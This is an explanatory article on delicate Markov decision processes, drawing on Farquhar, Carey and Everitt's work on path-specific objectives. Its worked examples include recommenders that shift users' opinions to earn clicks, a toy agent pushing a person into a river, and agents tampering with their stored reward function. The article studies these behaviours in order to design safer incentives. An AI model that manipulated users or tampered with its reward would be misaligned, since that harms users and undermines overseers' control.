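# Delicate Markov decision processes: separating the fragile and robust parts of an agent's environment

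## Decision processes, factored states and causal diagrams

A delicate Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent and its environment. The designer divides the environment's state at every time step into a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to its ends, and a robust part, which it may freely influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the model in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* as a tool for designing safe agents. They built it from two older frameworks, the factored Markov decision process and the causal influence diagram.

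Farquhar and colleagues address a problem that arises in recommenders, programs that choose which articles to show people and receive a reward for each click. A recommender can get more clicks by learning to guess what each user likes, or by changing users' tastes until they are narrow and easy to guess. A count of clicks does not distinguish between the two. Designing a reward that penalizes bad changes in taste would require someone to specify which tastes are right, which nobody can do, and it isn't obvious that anyone should. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to leave the reward alone and remove the recommender's incentive to change people's tastes. For this they need a notation that separates tastes from the rest of the environment and shows the paths by which an action leads to reward.

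### Markov decision processes

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by its states, actions, transition function and reward function. A state $x$ describes the environment at one moment. When the agent takes an action $a$ in state $x$, the transition function $P(x' \mid x, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $x'$, and the reward function $R(x, a)$ gives the number the agent receives as its reward. For the recommender, the state might record what each user currently likes and how often they visit, the action is the article it shows, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

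A decision process is Markov if, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state. This assumption is weaker than it sounds because it is a property of the model and not of the system, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. If yesterday's article still affects what a user will do tomorrow, the modeller can include that article in the state.

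A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's return is the total reward it collects. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps $T$, the horizon, the return is simply

$$\mathcal{U} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t .$$

If the process never stops, researchers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that the sum stays finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Farquhar and colleagues use a finite horizon, where one can still apply discounting by scaling the rewards. Since transitions are usually random, the agent aims to maximize the expected return, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, and a policy that achieves this maximum is optimal.

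A click adds 1 to the sum whether it comes from a well-chosen article or from a user whose tastes have narrowed. An optimal policy uses whichever mixture of the two gives the largest sum.

### Factored states

In the definition above a state is a single label, "state 11 of 16", with no parts. A factored MDP describes the state as a list of variables, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, and the next value of each variable depends directly on only a few of the current ones, which are its parents. If $u_i$ stands for the current values of the parents of variable $i$, the transition function becomes a product of small pieces:

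$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i' \mid u_i, a) .$$

Guestrin and colleagues illustrate this with a system administrator who looks after four computers in a ring. Each machine is either working or down. At every step the administrator earns money for each working machine and may reboot one of them, and a reboot always succeeds. A machine that nobody reboots depends on two things only, its own condition and that of the machine before it in the ring:

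| This machine now | Previous machine now | Chance that this machine works at the next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| working | working | 0.95 |
| working | down | 0.475 |
| down | working | 0.0475 |
| down | down | 0.0238 |

Suppose machine 2 is down and the other three are working. If the administrator does nothing, the chance that all four work at the next step is $0.95 \times 0.0475 \times 0.475 \times 0.95$, or about 2%. If she reboots machine 2, the second factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to about 43%. The remaining risk is mostly at machine 3, whose factor stays at 0.475 because its neighbour was down.

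Four machines with two conditions each make 16 states, so a flat transition table has $16 \times 16 = 256$ entries for each action. The factored version needs 8 entries per machine (four rows, two outcomes), or 32 in total. With forty machines, the flat table would have about $10^{24}$ entries and the factored one 320.

A factored model needs fewer numbers than a full transition table because the modeller leaves out some dependencies between features, and the difference shrinks as more dependencies are included. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe an office robot whose world has six features and 400 states. While the robot only drives round in a circle, the features evolve separately, and 66 numbers replace a table of 160,000. Once it also delivers coffee, some features depend on others and the count rises to 118.

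Leaving out a dependency is also a claim about the world. The product formula assumes that, given the current state, the machines fail independently of one another within a step, so a power cut that takes down all four at once would need its own variable. A missing dependency rules out only *immediate* influence. Machine 1 has no direct effect on machine 3, but its failure can bring down machine 2 at the next step and machine 3 at the one after, so someone who only ever touches machine 1 will eventually affect the whole ring.

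*Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000), which Farquhar and colleagues cite for the factored model, uses factoring to reduce the computation needed for planning, not to address safety. Its algorithms group states whose differences do not affect the expected value, which avoids going through the states one at a time. The paper reports significant reductions in computation on certain kinds of problem and identifies others on which the technique does poorly. Efficiency is still the usual reason for factoring. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use it to learn good policies from fewer samples. (Their "robust" describes policies that still perform well when the transition probabilities are uncertain, and is unrelated to the robust state of a delicate MDP.) From this literature,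 Farquhar and colleagues mainly take the practice of naming parts of the state separately, with $Z$ for the delicate part and $S$ for the robust part.

### Causal influence diagrams

Guestrin and colleagues draw their factored model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables at the next step that depend on it, and they mark the rewards with diamonds, a convention that they borrow from influence diagrams. So the two pieces of theory were already close. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes and arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, sort its nodes into three types:

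- chance nodes, which they call structure nodes, stand for features of the environment;
- decision nodes stand for the agent's choices;
- utility nodes stand for what the agent is trying to maximise.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's tail before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues also require that no arrow leave a utility node. Farquhar and colleagues drop this condition when they restate the definition, and their agents can observe their own rewards.

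In the ring of computers, machine 1 affects machine 2 and so on back to machine 1. The diagram still has no loops, because it has a separate node for each machine at each time step and every arrow points forward in time.

A small CID for the recommender has a decision node for the posts it shows ($D$), a chance node for the user's opinion ($O$) and a utility node for clicks ($U$). One arrow runs from $D$ to $U$ because people click on some posts more than others, another from $D$ to $O$ because posts change opinions, and a third from $O$ to $U$ because opinions affect clicking. The CID shows the two ways of earning a click as separate paths, $D \to U$ and $D \to O \to U$, whereas the MDP combined them in a single number.

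This reading requires the diagram to be causal. Arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not represent causes, so Everitt and colleagues have to assume that theirs do. If the modeller has drawn the wrong arrows, any conclusion about the agent's incentives applies to a different environment from the one the agent is in.

### Structural functions and interventions

The arrows show what can affect what, but not by how much. Calculating anything requires a structural causal influence model (SCIM), which adds functions and noise to the CID. Each chance or utility node has a structural function that computes its value from its parents and a noise term. The noise terms, called exogenous variables, represent everything the model leaves out. The SCIM also specifies a probability distribution over them, in which they are independent of each other. In the recommender, for example, $O = f_O(D, \mathcal{E}_O)$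 and $U = f_U(D, O, \mathcal{E}_U)$.

Decision nodes have no assigned functions until someone chooses a policy $\pi$, which supplies them and turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$. Everitt and colleagues develop their theory for one decision at a time, but it also applies to a process with many decisions if one assumes a policy for all the later ones.

All the randomness is in the noise, so once its value $\varepsilon$ is fixed, every other variable can be calculated. This makes it meaningful to ask what the *same* user, on the same day and in the same mood, would have done after seeing a different post.

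Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the remaining notation with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Call the choice $L$, attendance $A$ and performance in the test $T$. (In this example only, $A$ is attendance; elsewhere it is the agent's action.) The choice affects the test both directly and through attendance. The example comes without numbers, so here are some invented ones, with $L = 1$ for online and $L = 0$ for in person:

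$$A = 80 - 30L + \varepsilon_A, \qquad T = 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}A + 5L + \varepsilon_T .$$

Moving the lecture online reduces attendance by 30. Each attendee adds half a point to the class's score, and the recording directly adds 5 points because students can replay it. On an ordinary day, when both noise terms are zero, an in-person lecture draws 80 students and the score is 80.

An **intervention**, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the structural function of $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function alone. This differs from observing that $X$ equals $x$. A half-empty lecture hall is evidence that students are ill, but not if the lecturer has locked half the doors, because that intervention cuts attendance off from its usual causes.

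A **potential response** is the value that a variable takes under an intervention, which is written as a subscript. If $l$ stands for "online", then $A_l$ is the attendance under $do(L = l)$, which is $80 - 30 = 50$, and $T_l$ is the test score under the same intervention, which is $40 + 25 + 5 = 70$. Putting the lecture online therefore lowers the test score by 10 points.

How much of that loss is due to the empty seats? For this one needs a **nested potential response**, in which the value that the intervention sets is itself a potential response. $T_{A_l}$ is the score that would result if the lecture really took place in person but attendance were what it would have been online. Formally,

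$$T_{A_l}(\varepsilon) = T_{a}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{where} \quad a = A_l(\varepsilon) .$$

One first computes the online attendance, 50, and then substitutes it into the equation for $T$ with $L$ left at 0, which gives $40 + 25 = 65$. The effect through attendance is therefore a loss of 15 points, and the recording restores 5 of them. The two effects add up exactly only because the invented functions are linear. Both steps use the same $\varepsilon$, so if influenza has reduced attendance by ten that day, the online attendance to substitute is 40.

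No class ever takes a test under the conditions that $T_{A_l}$ describes, where the lecture is in person but attendance is what it would be for an online lecture. The value of $T_{A_l}$ is computed from the structural functions, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

The same method also works in reverse. If the lecture goes online but attendance is held at the 80 who would have come in person, the score is $40 + 40 + 5 = 85$. With $\bar{l}$ for "in person", this score is $T_{l, A_{\bar{l}}}$, which counts every effect of going online except its effect through attendance. Farquhar and colleagues score an agent's actions with an expression of the same form, with the delicate state in place of attendance. For the recommender, this would mean counting the clicks that a post gets from users whose tastes are as they would have been without the post.

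They also write $Y_\pi$ for the variable $Y$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $Y_{\pi,x}$ for the same variable when someone also intervenes to set $X$ to $x$. A nested expression such as $Z_{Y_\pi}$ means $Z$ under an intervention that sets $Y$ to the value it would have under $\pi$. Their explanation of this expression has $Y_x$ where the meaning requires $Y_\pi$.

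## What makes part of an environment delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call part of a state delicate when it is both *subtle*, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning an agent acting on purpose can easily push it to a bad outcome. Either property alone is tolerable. If designers cannot say what they want from a part of the state, but the agent cannot affect it, the gap in the reward does no damage. If the agent can easily affect it, but designers know exactly what they want, they can write that into the reward.

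A delicate state may or may not be *stable*, because stability is not part of the definition. A state is stable if actions that are not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still affect it while doing something else, so removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if those incidental effects are mostly harmless. A designer therefore has to find out whether each delicate state is stable.

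### Harm on purpose and harm by accident

The approach best suits a state that is hard to harm by accident but easy to harm on purpose. A wine glass is delicate in the ordinary sense, but it is a misleading example because it also breaks easily by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate part of an environment to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box opens after ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. A random sequence of ten moves works about once in a million tries ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$), while someone who knows the sequence succeeds every time. An agent with no reason to look for the sequence will very probably leave the box shut, even if it keeps handling it.

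The same contrast exists in computing, where a safe system withstands ordinary behaviour and a secure one withstands malicious behaviour. Some programs make the user type "Delete my_repo" before erasing a code repository. This makes them safer, because hardly anyone types that by mistake, but no more secure, because an attacker can type it too. Requiring a secret password would improve both safety and security. The approach applies best to settings that are safe in this sense but not secure.

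A recommender that maximizes clicks searches for whatever works, so obstacles that stop accidents don't stop it. It resembles an attacker only in this way, because it gets no reward for harm to users in itself.

Applying "on purpose" to a program requires a definition that does not depend on what the program thinks. Farquhar and colleagues adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention, and count an influence as intentional when the agent has an incentive to influence the variable and does influence it. One can apply this definition without knowing which algorithm the agent runs, but manipulability does depend on what the agent can do. For example, a program can manipulate a file if it has permission to write to it, but may not be able to otherwise.

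### Five sources of subtlety

"Hard to specify a reward for" covers several quite different difficulties, and Farquhar and colleagues list five.

There may be no defensible way to rank the possible values of $Z$, or it may be wrong to write a ranking down. With political views, for example, even a designer who felt able to rank them should not build a system that moves people up the ranking.

Vagueness is a milder problem. A sensible ordering exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it. For example, most people can tell a civil thread on an online forum from a nasty one, but a formula that counts insults will miss sarcasm and penalize jokes between friends. Reward modelling researchers tackle this directly by training a reward function on people's judgements, while Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid the problem.

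Sometimes the designers can specify a reward but cannot enforce it. For example, if $Z$ is the physical memory that holds the reward function, they can easily specify a large penalty for altering that memory, but the alteration may erase the penalty.

Part of an environment can also be delicate for legal reasons. A firm that owns an asset could specify and enforce a reward for raising the asset's market price, but deliberately influencing the price may be market manipulation.

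The last source, which Farquhar and colleagues call structural, is a deliberate division of roles. The designers could reward the agent for $Z$ but choose not to. For example, a second agent might use $Z$ to measure the first agent's performance, and $Z$ becomes less informative if the first agent starts trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges, whom a society may ask to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

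Only the first two of these fit the phrase "hard to specify" well. A reward for a higher share price, for example, is easy to specify. More accurately, a state is subtle when designers have a good reason not to rely on a reward for it. This distinction matters because better methods for learning rewards from people might one day deal with the forum, but they would not help with the judge.

### Why it is not enough to leave the delicate state out of the reward

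Farquhar and colleagues point out that when there is no acceptable reward for $Z$, leaving $Z$ out of the reward fails if $Z$ and $S$ interact. The agent can then use $Z$ to get what it wants from $S$.

In one toy environment, for example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, and the reward is only 1. The short path would bring a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push this person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

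Suppose the designers write the reward purely in terms of the ice cream that the agent ends up with, which belongs to the robust state. The person's position, the delicate state, appears nowhere in the reward. An agent that maximizes its return barges all the same, since barging and then taking the short path earns $0 + 10$ and the long path earns 1. Its action changes where the person is, this determines where the agent can go, and where the agent can go determines the reward:

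$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 .$$

Leaving $Z$ out of the reward removes only the direct arrow from $Z$ to $R$. That would be enough if $Z$ did not influence $S$, or if the agent did not influence $Z$. Neither is true of a recommender and its users. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a system rewarded only for clicks may still gain by making users more emotional, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

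With a stored reward function, the designers cannot leave $Z$ out even in principle, because any reward they write has to pass through $Z$, the mechanism that turns everything else into a number.

### Testing the definition on cases

Manipulable and stable are separate properties, which gives four combinations:

| | Stable | Not stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Manipulable** | Deliberate harm is easy and accidents are rare, so removing the incentive helps most (a puzzle box) | Harm is easy either way, and removing the incentive does not prevent the accidents (a vase in a corridor) |
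| **Not manipulable** | Little can go wrong (a repository behind a secret password) | Accidents do harm, but nobody can cause the harm at will (examples are hard to find) |

The bottom right-hand cell is nearly empty because an agent that can break something by accident can usually break it deliberately by doing the same thing again. The only exceptions would be systems so erratic that nobody could repeat the accident. The top left-hand cell has members, but membership is a matter of degree. As Farquhar and colleagues note, no manipulable state is stable under every possible behaviour, since an agent might always perform the harmful sequence by chance.

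The stored reward function best fits the description of a delicate part of the environment. It is subtle because the designers cannot enforce a penalty for changing it, and a capable program with access to it can manipulate it. It is also plausibly stable, since a program doing something else will seldom rewrite that particular piece of memory. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate.

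**Political beliefs** are clearly subtle, but the other two properties are harder to establish. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that beliefs are relatively stable because most people can think critically and independently while influences pull them in many directions. These scattered influences may roughly cancel out, while a recommender's influence adds up if, day after day, it picks whichever article moves a person in one useful direction. Beliefs could then be both stable and easy for a recommender to push. But these are claims about people, and the definition doesn't help to check them.

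A market price doesn't fit neatly into the category of manipulable state. Such state is meant to be state that deliberate action can push to a bad outcome, but a price of 103 is not in itself worse than a price of 100. The objection is to how the price was moved, since honest purchases also move prices and nobody minds. So far, the case suits an approach concerned with what an agent uses as a means.

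However, a trader has good reasons to consider its own effect on the price. A large order drives up the price the buyer pays, so a sensible buyer splits it into smaller ones. An agent that ignored every effect it had through the price would also ignore this cost. It might then place enormous orders and move the price further than a trader who took the cost into account.

The **vase in a corridor** fits worst, although it is the one that most people would call delicate. It is not subtle, because everyone prefers it whole and the designers can subtract something from the reward if it breaks. It is not stable either, because a robot carrying boxes past it may smash it just by turning round. The robot never had an incentive to break the vase, so there is no incentive to remove. In a delicate MDP, the fragile vase belongs in the *robust* state, with a penalty for breaking it.

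The example of the person on the short path is open to the same doubt about subtlety. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty would work in an environment this simple. If the penalty for barging is 11, barging and taking the short path earns $-1$, and the agent prefers the long path. The example shows how an agent comes to use part of the state as a means, but not why a designer couldn't write the reward.

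### Robust MDPs and the limits of an agent's control

The "robust" part of the state is the part that designers leave open to the agent's influence, usually because they know how to value it. It can still be easy to break, as the vase shows. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the bandwidth that a recommender's suggestions use, which a company may know exactly how to price.

A "robust MDP", which Schnitzer and colleagues study, is a different kind of model. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), such a model has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state for each state and action, where an ordinary MDP has just one. In one of the paper's examples, an action moves the process forward with a probability between about 0.36 and 0.64. The agent looks for a policy that does as well as possible if an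 adversary chooses the probability from that range.

Such a model doesn't separate the parts of the state that the agent may use from the parts it should leave alone. A delicate MDP does, but its transition function is ordinary. The two ideas are independent, and a designer who was unsure how users' tastes change could reasonably want both.

The split between delicate and robust parts is also different from the split between what an agent can and cannot affect. Carey and colleagues extend their lecture example by adding student illness, the number of graduate students in the class and the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper. The lecturer's decision affects attendance and test results but none of these added variables, as can be seen by following the arrows out of the decision in the diagram.

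The arrows do not show whether the lecturer *may* use attendance to raise test results. One person might think it proper to get students into the room, while another might think adults should decide for themselves whether to come. The delicate/robust split is a judgement of this kind. It covers only things the agent can affect, since other variables need no protection. The split also differs from marking features as free or locked, because delicate state may change, even through the agent's actions, as long as the agent isn't using the change as a means to an end.

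### Who decides what is delicate

The mathematics of a delicate MDP does not require the part labelled $Z$ to be subtle or manipulable. A designer could put the weather in $Z$ and people's beliefs in $S$, and the theorems would still hold.

Saying that an agent should not use some part of the state as a means is a moral judgement, and the subtlety and manipulability of that part are reasons for making it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is "a complicated ethical decision", but they do not say who should make the decision or how.

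They make such a decision in their own simulation of a recommender, where they treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty, which determines how often people come back, as robust. They assume that it is wrong to try to influence preferences but fine to build loyalty through good service. Many people would agree, but someone trying to spend less time on their phone might not, because this partition leaves the agent free to influence how often that person returns.

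The people who choose the partition may also have different interests from the people it is meant to protect. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, remark that an amoral social media company might be happy for its algorithm to change users' opinions in return for more clicks, while the users would strongly object. If the company chooses the partition by itself, it may well put opinions in $S$.

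Even if everyone agrees on the ethics, someone still has to turn that agreement into variables, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is unclear "how to carve up reality". Armstrong and Gorman give an example of what can go wrong. A mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, blames the defeat on not having that sword, and buys one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good.

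Protecting the player's ranking of the items seems right, but it may not be enough. The match also teaches the player how the game works, including that a sword is useful, and this seems a good reason to buy one. The belief that the flashy sword wins fights could be part of either the ranking or the player's knowledge of the game. If it is part of the knowledge and the designer protects only the ranking, the agent can still exploit the belief. More generally, Carey and colleagues state that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

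The designer could also put knowledge of the game into $Z$. One commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post considers this and finds that each additional variable protected this way leaves the agent less able to increase purchases. With enough variables protected, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random. A larger $Z$ therefore protects more but makes the agent less useful, and there is no neutral point at which to stop adding variables.

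The same commenter observes that the number of nodes on a path depends on the level of abstraction the modeller chooses. A modeller can replace a chain of nodes with a single arrow, or expand an arrow into a chain, and get equivalent predictions, but the choices about what to protect will differ. If the diagram has one arrow from the match to the purchase, it contains no ranking to put in $Z$, so whoever drew the arrow has settled part of the ethical question, perhaps without noticing.

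## The delicate decision process over time

Farquhar and colleagues define a delicate $T$-step MDP (Definition 4.1) as a factored MDP whose state at each time step $t$ consists of a delicate state $Z_t$ and a robust state $S_t$. The designer decides which variables are delicate. Capital letters stand for random variables and lowercase letters for their values.

A full state is therefore a pair, $(s, z)$, and the set of all full states is the product $\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{Z}$, which contains every combination of a robust value with a delicate one. The paper prints the union $\mathcal{S} \cup \mathcal{Z}$ instead, which must be a slip, because each member of the union is a single robust or delicate value, not a pair. If a user can have ten tastes and three levels of loyalty, the product has 30 members and the union only 13. Boutilier and colleagues also use a product to define a factored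 state space.

With the state split in two, the transition function becomes $p(s', z' \mid s, z, a)$. The reward, $r(s, s', z, z', a)$, is a function of the same five quantities. It includes the states before and after the action because some rewards depend on what changed. For example, a designer who wants to penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but not for entering a room where the vase is already broken, has to compare $s$ with $s'$.

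Designers have good reason not to reward delicate state, and they can usually write a reward function that ignores $z$ and $z'$. They cannot do this when $Z$ is a stored reward function, so the general model has to let the reward depend on both arguments.

### Building the diagram

At step 0 the diagram has chance nodes for $Z_0$ and $S_0$, a utility node for any initial reward $R_0$, and a decision node for the action $A_0$. Farquhar and colleagues draw information links as dashed lines from the other three nodes to $A_0$. Every later step has the same links, so the agent always observes the delicate state, the robust state and its latest reward before it acts.

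It is fine for an agent to look at the delicate state. For example, a recommender that looks at a user's tastes and picks a suitable article gets clicks in the way its designers hoped.

Seeing the reward makes no difference to an agent that already knows how its environment works, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. An agent that doesn't know the transition or reward function can learn about them from past rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents this ignorance with extra nodes for the unknown parameters, which have no information link to any decision. It then links all earlier states, actions and rewards to each decision, since these are evidence about the parameters.

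The order of observation also determines which action a reward can depend on. The agent sees $R_t$ before it chooses $A_t$, so an arrow from $A_t$ to $R_t would create a loop. The reward function must therefore use the previous action, so $R_{t+1}$ can depend on $S_t$, $Z_t$, $A_t$, $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$. As a result, $R_0$ depends only on the initial state, and the last action, $A_T$, has no effect.

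Step 1 adds $S_1$, $Z_1$ and $R_1$. Each of the two new state nodes can have arrows from $S_0$, $Z_0$ and $A_0$, which makes six arrows, and the same six connect every later pair of steps:

| Arrow | What can happen | Example for a recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A_t \to S_{t+1}$ | The agent directly influences the robust state | A good article makes a user more likely to return |
| $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | The agent directly influences the delicate state | An article changes what a user likes |
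| $S_t \to S_{t+1}$ | The robust state persists or develops | A loyal user stays loyal |
| $S_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | The robust state influences the delicate state | A user who visits often picks up the tastes of the site |
| $Z_t \to S_{t+1}$ | The delicate state influences the robust state | A user with narrow tastes comes back more often |
| $Z_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | The delicate state persists or develops | Tastes last from one day to the next |

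If the reward depends only on the robust state, the action $A_0$ can affect the reward at step 1 only through $A_0 \to S_1 \to R_1$. The action may also change the delicate state $Z_1$, but that change can't affect the reward until step 2, through $A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. If the action influences the delicate state through the robust state, that influence can't affect the reward until step 3, through $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$.

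This is why a diagram of a single step would be no use here. Farquhar and colleagues draw three time points and use dots for the rest. Everitt and colleagues also use three in most of their diagrams, because that is enough to show how effects carry over from one step to the next while keeping the diagrams readable.

A route from $A_0$ to $S_k$ passes through either the robust or the delicate state at each of the $k-1$ steps in between, so there are $2^{k-1}$ routes, not counting those through the agent's later decisions. Only one of these routes avoids the delicate state entirely, which is one in 16 for $S_5$ and one in 512 for $S_{10}$.

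These counts don't measure how much influence travels along each route. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means only that $Y$ *can* depend on $X$, and the probabilities attached to $Y$ may ignore $X$ completely. A diagram can therefore prove that an agent has no use for influencing some variable, but it can never prove that the agent has one. (The formal test for an incentive rests on the same fact.)

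### Influence within a single step

Farquhar and colleagues let variables depend only on the most recent time step, which leaves no arrow between $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$. As with the machines in the ring, the two parts of the next state are then independent of each other once the current state and action are known:

$$p(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = p(s' \mid s, z, a)\, p(z' \mid s, z, a).$$

The joint transition function on the left is more general than the product on the right, and some environments need it. In one version of Boutilier and colleagues' office robot, the robot has a 0.3 chance of spilling its coffee as it leaves the hallway, and if it does, a 0.5 chance of also losing the mail. It therefore loses both with probability 0.15. Multiplying the separate chances of losing the coffee (0.3) and the mail (0.15) would give 0.045.

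Boutilier and colleagues deal with this by drawing an arrow between two variables at the same time step, which they call a synchronic arc. A designer can do the same in a delicate MDP, as long as the arrows form no loop. The designer can instead redefine the variables to remove the dependence, but this can change what the model implies about the delicate state, as the next example shows.

### Cats and pandas

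A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, apparently by Koen Holtman, contains an example small enough to work out by hand. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user either clicks on the next suggestion or leaves. The user clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. The user clicks on the first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but doing so changes the user's opinion of pandas, and the user then clicks on every later panda post. The agent's predictive model contains these probabilities, and its objective is to get as many clicks as possible.

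Let the delicate state $Z$ be the user's opinion of pandas, which starts as "indifferent" and may become "fond", and let the robust state $S$ be the user's presence on the site. Staying and clicking are the same thing here, so the reward is 1 if the user is still present after a suggestion and 0 otherwise. Opinion does not appear in it. The transitions for a user who is present are:

| Opinion now | Post | What happens next |
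| --- | --- | --- |
| indifferent | cat | stays with probability 0.5, opinion unchanged |
| indifferent | panda | stays and becomes fond with probability 0.4; otherwise leaves, still indifferent |
| fond | panda | stays, still fond |

Users who leave do not return. The comment gives no figure for showing a cat post to someone who already likes pandas, but that figure isn't necessary for the calculation.

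If the site shows only cats, half the users click on the first post, a quarter on the second, and so on. The expected number of clicks from $n$ posts is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + \cdots + 0.5^n = 1 - 0.5^n .$$

If it shows only pandas, 60% of users leave at once and the other 40% click on everything, which gives $0.4n$.

| Number of posts | All cats | All pandas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
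| 3 | 0.875 | 1.2 |
| 5 | about 0.97 | 2.0 |

With a thousand users and five posts, panda posts drive away 600 users immediately but still get 2,000 clicks, while cat posts get about 970. However long the sequence, cat posts never get more than one click per user on average.

Mixing cats and pandas does not help. With two posts, a cat followed by a panda gets an expected $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$ clicks. A panda followed by a cat gets 0.6 if fond users click on cats as often as everyone else does, and could at best equal two pandas. With five posts, if the site opens with a cat, it can expect at most 1.6 clicks from the remaining four, so the total is at most $0.5 \times (1 + 1.6) = 1.3$. The panda sequence is therefore optimal for two or more posts.

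With a single post there is no step 2, so a changed opinion can't affect clicks, and the agent shows a cat. With two posts, it can affect them through the route $A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, and the agent switches to pandas, although its reward still includes nothing about opinions. The agent gives up 0.1 of a click on the first post to change the opinion.

In this example, the numbers make the switch happen as soon as the route appears, but with other numbers it could happen later. Suppose fond users click on a panda post with probability 0.8 instead of 1. Two panda posts then earn $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$, less than the 0.75 from two cat posts, so the agent would leave opinions alone. With three posts, pandas earn 0.976 and cats earn 0.875, so the agent would change opinions. The diagram is identical in both versions. A designer who tested the second version on sessions of two posts would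 see the agent show only cats, and might wrongly conclude that longer sessions were safe too.

**Keeping opinion and presence together.** The example also needs the more general transition function because a single click both keeps the user on the site and changes their opinion. After a first panda post, every user still present has become fond of pandas. If a modeller recorded separate 0.4 chances of staying and of becoming fond, and multiplied them, the model would include users who stayed but were still indifferent. The chance of a second click from someone still present would fall to $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$, and two panda posts would earn $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.656$. Two cat posts would then earn more than two panda posts, and the modeller would predict the wrong behaviour.

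An arrow from $S_{t+1}$ to $Z_{t+1}$ fixes this, because whether the user is still present after the post shows whether they clicked. Alternatively, the modeller can assume that everyone who *sees* a panda post becomes fond of pandas, including the 60% who then leave. This restores independence and gives the same expected clicks, since people who have left never see another post. But out of a thousand users, all of them now change their opinions, compared with 400 in the original example. Two models can therefore have the same rewards but differ in how much the agent affects the delicate state.

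**Choosing the length of a step.** Everitt and colleagues say that in ordinary MDPs, dividing continuous time into sufficiently fine steps should make little difference. In a delicate MDP, steps that are too long can hide what the designer wants to see. In the comment, the agent chooses all five posts in advance. It loses nothing, because all it could learn along the way is that the user has left. One could therefore treat the whole sequence as one action in a single-step process.

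The pandas would still earn 2.0 and the cats about 0.97, but the only path from the action to the reward would run through the user's activity on the site. The designer would have no opinion on that path to protect, even though the pandas earn more only because opinions change. The steps have to be short enough that a change in the delicate state comes at one step and its payoff at a later one.

### Taking arrows away

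The general diagram includes every arrow a problem might need, but many problems need fewer. In the simplest case, no arrow runs from the agent's actions or the robust state to the delicate state. The delicate state then changes independently of both, as the weather does, and the agent can observe it and adapt but cannot use it as a means to an end. Farquhar and colleagues use this reduced diagram to score an agent's actions, even when the real environment has the missing arrows.

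An agent that lacks direct influence on the delicate state can still influence it indirectly. For example, a site might be unable to publish anything persuasive itself, but suggest which other people a user might follow. If the designer treats the list of people as robust and the user's opinions as delicate, there is no arrow $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$. The agent can still fill the list with people who will change the user's mind, and the effect on the user's opinions then arrives at step 3 instead of step 2.

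**Removing $Z \to S$** gives the usual model of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles on the grid hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each parameter flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on its tile. The reward is

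$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

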